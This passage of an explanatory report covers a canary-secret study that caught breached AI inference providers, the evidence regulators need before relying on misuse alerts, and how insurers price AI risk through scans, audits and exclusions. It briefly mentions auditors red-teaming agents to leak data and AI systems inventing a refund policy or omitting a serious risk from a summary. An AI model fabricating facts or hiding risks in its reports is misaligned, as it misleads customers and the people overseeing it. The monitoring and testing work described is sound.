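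Each piece of bait was a secret that existed nowhere else, such as a password, a web address or an access key for an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) account. Moore's team put each secret in one prompt, sent that prompt to one provider and never used the secret again (Faisal, 2026, *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*). Moore controlled the systems that would receive any attempt to use a secret, so if someone tried one, the team could tell which prompt it came from and which provider had received that prompt.

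The tests ran from July to November 2026. Attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, which are companies that run models for other businesses. The earliest break-in was in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew until Dragos told them, according to KIberblick's *Dragos* (2026). Intermediaries had also read prompts and passed them to companies that should never have received them, even when the request specified zero data retention (ZDR). Attackers tried some of the stolen AWS keys within hours, according to McDaniel's *Dragos Canary Study* (2026).

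Constantin (2026) reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, dropped three of them after the findings. KIberblick adds that OpenRouter removed 125 endpoints, the addresses to which software sends requests, from its list of those eligible for zero data retention (ZDR). OpenRouter says attackers did not compromise its own systems.

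McDaniel concludes that ZDR is "a promise, not a control". McDaniel's employer, GitGuardian, has an interest in that view because it sells tools that keep secrets out of prompts, but the evidence supports the conclusion. The study found two problems. A provider may break its promise by ignoring a ZDR setting, and even if it keeps the promise, an intruder in its systems can copy each prompt while the model is processing it.

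Bait reveals a leak only if somebody uses it. Suppose a researcher sends a provider 10,000 bait prompts and no one tries any of the secrets in them. By the rule of three, the share of prompts that are both leaked and tried is probably below 0.03%. If thieves try only one stolen secret in 100, the provider could still be leaking up to 3% of its prompts. A provider that secretly stored every prompt but never tried the secrets would pass the test, so the three breaches are a minimum.

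PSP and EFS reduce part of this risk, because a provider that keeps no archive has less for an intruder to steal. But the text still passes through the provider's machines in readable form unless the provider also uses confidential computing. Each customer's storage also becomes a target.

### What a regulator would need before relying on the signal

Suppose OpenAI told a regulator that it had received 400 high-severity alerts about biological threats in a month. The regulator couldn't tell whether this meant 400 dangerous customers, four or none. It would need to know what the category covers, how many interactions the detection software examined and how many customers the software didn't monitor. It would also need to know when the software changed, since a new version could double the number of alerts even if people used the model in the same way.

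An independent auditor could then estimate the precision by checking a random sample of 100 of the 400 cases. The auditor would need permission to read the full alerts and the text, which the customers already have. If ten of the 100 cases were real, the true precision would probably be between 5% and 18%. The sample would have to be random because customers with something to hide wouldn't volunteer their cases.

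Sampling is a poor way to find missed cases. If one interaction in 10,000 is misuse, an auditor who read 10,000 unflagged interactions would expect to find at most about one example, and might not recognise an attack from a single part of it. Planting test cases, as Dragos did with its bait, would work better. With the help of willing customers, an auditor could stage attacks across many sessions and count how many the system caught. If the system caught all 300 staged attacks, it would probably miss no more than 1% of similar attacks, but real attackers might do something the auditor hadn't thought of.

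The regulator would also have to know that the software was running on all the traffic it was supposed to cover. As with GPU monitors, a month without alerts proves little by itself. Attestation could help, within its limits, and so could planting test cases at unpredictable times.

Finally, the evidence has to survive until someone needs it. A guilty customer who has the only copy of a conversation could edit or delete it. The provider could guard against this by keeping a hash of each exchange, as chips would do for training runs in Shavit's scheme. The hash wouldn't reveal a long conversation, but it would expose any later change to the customer's copy. Neither company's announcement mentions such a check.

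Without these safeguards, an alert that the regulator can't trace to evidence justifies questioning the customer but not punishing it. The regulator also needs authority over the customer, but the European Commission's powers under the AI Act apply to the model provider, which under EFS may have no text to hand over. If the customer keeps its records for only the required 30 days, a regulator that takes six weeks to get a court order will probably find them gone.

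## What insurers can infer about a company's AI risk

An alert that is too weak to justify punishing a company may still help an insurer decide what to charge it. A regulator usually has to show that a company broke a rule, while an insurer has to estimate how much each customer is likely to cost. It can be wrong about many individual customers as long as its estimates are about right for the group. The basic quantity is:

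expected loss = chance of a claim × average cost of a claim

Suppose companies that let AI agents make payments without a person's approval have a 2% chance of a claim each year, compared with 1% for other companies. In any year, 98% of the riskier group will have no claim, so knowing that a company is in that group does little to predict whether it will have one. But if the average claim costs $500,000, each company in the group has an expected loss of $10,000 a year instead of $5,000, and the insurer can charge it accordingly.

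### How well outside scans predicted breaches

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because an insurer can examine parts of a customer's network from outside. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach* (2015), Liu, Sarabi and colleagues tested how much this reveals. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation without its cooperation. Five were signs of poor management, such as web servers with untrusted security certificates. Most of the others counted the organisation's internet addresses that appeared on public blacklists for spam, phishing or scanning other networks. The researchers drew incidents from more than 1,000 public reports from 2013 and 2014, then trained a classifier on the earlier incidents and tested it on the later ones.

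The classifier caught 90% of the organisations that later had a reported incident and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. At a stricter setting, the figures were 88% and 4%. The group of measurements that was most useful on its own described how an organisation's blacklistings changed over time, including how long it took to clean up. Liu and colleagues suggest that an organisation's people and procedures change more slowly than the threats it faces, so past carelessness helps predict future incidents.

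Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers and 100 of them suffer a breach each year. At the first setting, the classifier flags 90 of those 100 and 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of flagged customers have a breach. Of the 8,920 customers it doesn't flag, 10 have a breach, or about 0.1%. A flagged customer is therefore about 74 times as likely to have a breach as an unflagged one. If a breach costs $1 million on average, the expected annual loss is about $83,000 for a flagged customer and $1,100 for an unflagged one.

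If only one customer in 1,000 had a breach each year, fewer than 1% of the customers the classifier flagged would have one, so a flag could not serve as proof of a breach. But flagged customers would still be about 80 times as likely to have a breach as unflagged ones, so the classifier would be almost as useful for ranking customers by risk as it is when breaches are more common.

A real insurer would probably see a smaller difference, because companies applying for the same insurance would be more alike than the comparison group Liu and colleagues drew at random from about 2.9 million owners of internet addresses. They also believe that most incidents go unreported, so some of the organisations they counted as safe may have had breaches. And they predicted public incidents rather than insurance claims, so their incidents included defaced websites as well as costly thefts of customer data.

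### What a scan misses about AI

A scan reveals much less about AI risk. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, written by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum for the insurance analytics company CyberCube, notes that a scan can show that a company uses Claude but can't easily show what for. One company may use it to tidy up emails and another to approve loans.

The security weaknesses that cyber insurers look for are also a poor guide to AI losses. Erin Kenneally, who runs a company that aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risk, reviewed 357 publicly reported AI incidents from about April 2025 to March 2026. In 329 of them (92%), no standard cybersecurity control would have helped, according to *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026). Kenneally has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and public reports may over-represent embarrassing chatbot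 errors. The conclusion is still plausible, because many AI losses involve no intruder, and strong passwords and prompt software updates don't stop an authorised chatbot from inventing a refund policy.

Insurers have collected little data on companies' AI risk. In mid-2025, the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting firms at the Lloyd's of London insurance market, received 144 responses to a survey about possible AI losses. Its *LMA survey maps underwriters' views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026) describes this as an opinion survey. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the Washington think tank CSIS, the survey's report acknowledged that it isn't always clear whether a customer uses AI at all.

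Underwriters may also be too trusting. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed thought their customers' AI risk management was adequate, but only one in five businesses in another survey said they had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

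### What insurers ask for when they cover AI

Asking companies directly is the cheapest way for insurers to learn more. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a Lloyd's insurer, now require answers to structured questions about AI governance. Answers can cover things a scan can't, such as which systems an agent can reach and who approves its actions. But Laux and colleagues expect even honest answers to be wrong or incomplete, because AI use spreads quickly within a company. For example, the person who fills in the form may not know that the sales team connected an agent to the customer database last week.

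An audit provides stronger evidence. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco start-up, insures companies whose AI agents it has certified against its own standard, AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), the auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously. The price of cover is meant to reflect how safe the agent is. Outside testers repeat the evaluations every quarter. According to arc42's *AIUC-1*, the standard also calls for logs and audit trails of agents' actions, which would help an investigator reconstruct what happened before a claim.

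AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this arrangement to credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on claims if they certified unsafe agents. This incentive is real but weakens if reinsurers bear most of the losses or if claims arrive years after AIUC collects the certificate fees.

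A certificate also covers only particular agents, tools and model versions, so a company could submit its most careful agent for testing and run ten others that nobody has examined.

CSIS describes several other products, which need different amounts of information:

| Product | What it covers | Highest limit CSIS gives |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's aiSure | An AI system performing worse than an agreed accuracy or error rate | None given |
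| Armilla, backed by the Lloyd's syndicates Chaucer and Axis Capital | Underperformance, invented or inaccurate output, regulatory violations | $25 million |
| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | $50 million |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | None given |
| AXA XL's cyber endorsement | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights and breaches of the EU's AI Act, for companies with their own models | None given |

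The AXA XL endorsement doesn't cover companies that only use a service such as ChatGPT. According to CSIS, this is because an insurer can check how a company built and tested its own model, but a company that uses someone else's model can't show the insurer much about it.

Continuous monitoring would give insurers a live record instead of a company's occasional answers. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor, a start-up, wants to monitor every agent a customer runs, block dangerous actions and insure the remaining risk. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) proposes basing the price of cover on agents' observable behaviour, the setting they work in and how much customers could lose.

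Some useful records would contain no prompts. An agent that makes 1,000 refunds a month, each capped at $100, can't refund more than $100,000 a month, whatever it says to customers. Car insurers use mileage similarly, to measure how much opportunity there is for an accident. But blocking a dangerous action means inspecting it first, so Harbor's software would need much more access than an outsider working from restricted telemetry has. Even then, some misbehaviour, such as omitting a serious risk from a summary, may leave no trace in a log of actions.

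Incident logs can also mislead an insurer about which companies are careful. A company that reviews its agents' work every day will record more errors than one that never reviews it. If the insurer charged more for every recorded error, it would reward companies for not reviewing their agents' work.

### Too few claims to test the prices

An insurer has to compare this evidence with claims to know whether any of it predicts losses. Under a traditional actuarial rule, estimating claim frequency to within 5%, with 90% confidence, takes about (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims. An insurer with 1,000 customers and a 1% annual claim rate would need about 108 years to collect that many. A rougher estimate would take less time, but the AI models its customers use may change several times a year.

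Insurers would find it even harder to tell whether certification reduces risk. Suppose 500 certified customers make five claims in a year and 500 uncertified ones make ten. Certification may have halved the risk, but even if it had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the certified group's favour about 15% of the time. The certified customers might also have been more careful to begin with.

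The cost of a claim is no easier to estimate. CSIS's examples of losses from AI-generated falsehoods and legal disputes range from 812 Canadian dollars, for a wrong answer by Air Canada's chatbot, to $1.5 billion, for Anthropic's copyright settlement. No insurer would cover such different kinds of loss in one policy at one price. Even so, an insurer could learn almost nothing from a few dozen small claims about the rare large ones that could bankrupt it.

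Performance insurance such as aiSure avoids part of this problem, because an AI system makes errors far more often than it causes claims. If a tool makes 10,000 decisions a month with an error rate of 2%, the insurer would expect 200 errors, give or take about 14. A rise to 300 would be obvious within a month. Counting errors requires someone to check the decisions, and it works only for tasks with clear right answers. The insurer still has to estimate how much an error costs.

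### One failure, thousands of claims

Insurance depends on customers not all having losses at once. If 10,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim in a given year, the insurer can expect about 100 claims that year and will almost never receive more than 140.

In an extreme case, half of that risk comes from a single model that every customer uses, which has a 0.5% chance each year of failing in a way that harms all of them. The insurer still averages about 100 claims a year, but a typical year has 50, and about one year in 200 has 10,000, which cost $10 billion. There's a 90% chance of going 20 years without such a failure, so the insurer could learn little about this risk from a long run of good results. Careful audits of each customer wouldn't help much either, because the risk comes from the model they share.

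Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, quoted by CSIS, says insurers can't afford a mistake by one AI provider that becomes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. But the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter argues, according to Actuarial Review, that AI alone doesn't create the kind of single point of failure that usually worries catastrophe modelers, though it will probably make cyber incidents more frequent and severe. Ordinary software can also fail for many customers at once, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024. How bad an AI failure would be depends on whether customers use the model for similar tasks, how quickly they notice the failure and whether they can switch to another model.

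Knowing that a company uses Claude is a poor guide to the company's own risk. An outside scan is most useful to an insurer for identifying each customer's main model provider, so that the insurer can limit how many customers depend on the same one. A count based on the scan would miss indirect use, such as a payroll service that runs on Claude without the knowledge of the companies that use it.

### Exclusions and the problem of proof

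An insurer can refuse to cover a risk it can't estimate. But until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they may cover AI losses by default, which insurers call silent cover. AIUC and its co-authors estimate that more than 90% of insurers' AI exposure is silent, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. Some in the industry call such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

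In January 2026, three standard exclusions for generative AI became available to American insurers. They come from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, which drafts policy language that much of the industry uses. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury from general liability cover when they arise out of generative AI. CG 35 08 applies to harm from products and finished work. The narrowest, CG 40 48, removes only personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation (Insurance Services Office, *Exclusion*, 2025). It defines generative AI as a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", so the exclusion could apply to much more than chatbots.

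*The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that an insurance marketplace had counted 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July, 2,369 of them in force. These records are regulatory filings, not policies, and insurers don't have to use the exclusions they file. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

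An exclusion saves the insurer from having to estimate AI risk in advance, but after a loss, American law generally requires the insurer to prove that the exclusion applies, which can be harder. Rosanes describes a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If part of the building later fails, the insurer may have to show that the failure arose out of that estimate. A subscription receipt would show that the contractor had access to a chatbot, and account records might show a request on the same afternoon as the estimate. Neither would show what the contractor asked or whether the answer affected the building. Weak evidence like this is useful for ranking customers, but often not for proving a particular act.

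W.R. Berkley, another American insurer, has drafted an exclusion that mostly avoids this problem. It applies to claims involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover because a lawsuit accuses it of using AI, even if it never did. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes an insurance lawyer who says no leading case has yet shown how courts will interpret AI exclusions.

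### Whether insurers will demand better data

In the optimistic case, safe companies have a reason to share evidence. If sharing earns a discount, the companies that stay silent will be riskier on average, and the insurer can charge them more. The safest of those companies then have a reason to share too. Insurers have raised standards this way before. American fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and its model codes became the basis of many local laws.

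In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers cited by CSIS, more than 90% wanted cover for AI threats and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect a dedicated market for AI cover to develop, as one did for cyber risks.

But discounts reward safety only if the insurer can check the evidence, and cyber insurers often didn't check it. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS discusses, found that they competed on price and breadth of cover while their security requirements stayed shallow. An insurer that demanded quarterly tests could lose customers to one that asked five questions. CSIS concludes that governments should license independent verifiers. CSIS's sponsor, the non-profit Fathom, developed that idea, but the history of cyber insurance supports the case for some outside check.

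Excluding AI from coverage is simpler, and CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to do so by April 2026. In July, Verisk confirmed that it was considering further exclusions for AI agents. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's existing exclusions, told Insurance Journal that without them an underwriter might refuse to insure a company at all. Competition could discourage exclusions, since a policy that excludes AI is worth less to a company that uses AI everywhere.

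Some customers are likely to pay for regular testing, while others are likely to have AI excluded from their cover. A company that sells AI agents to banks may need a certificate to win contracts, so it has a reason to pay for testing whatever the insurance costs. A builder who pays $20,000 a year for liability cover and would pay 10% more to include AI is offering $2,000 to cover both the added risk and any checks. For that price, an insurer can afford a questionnaire and perhaps an automated scan. If those don't predict losses well enough, the insurer can use an existing AI exclusion instead.
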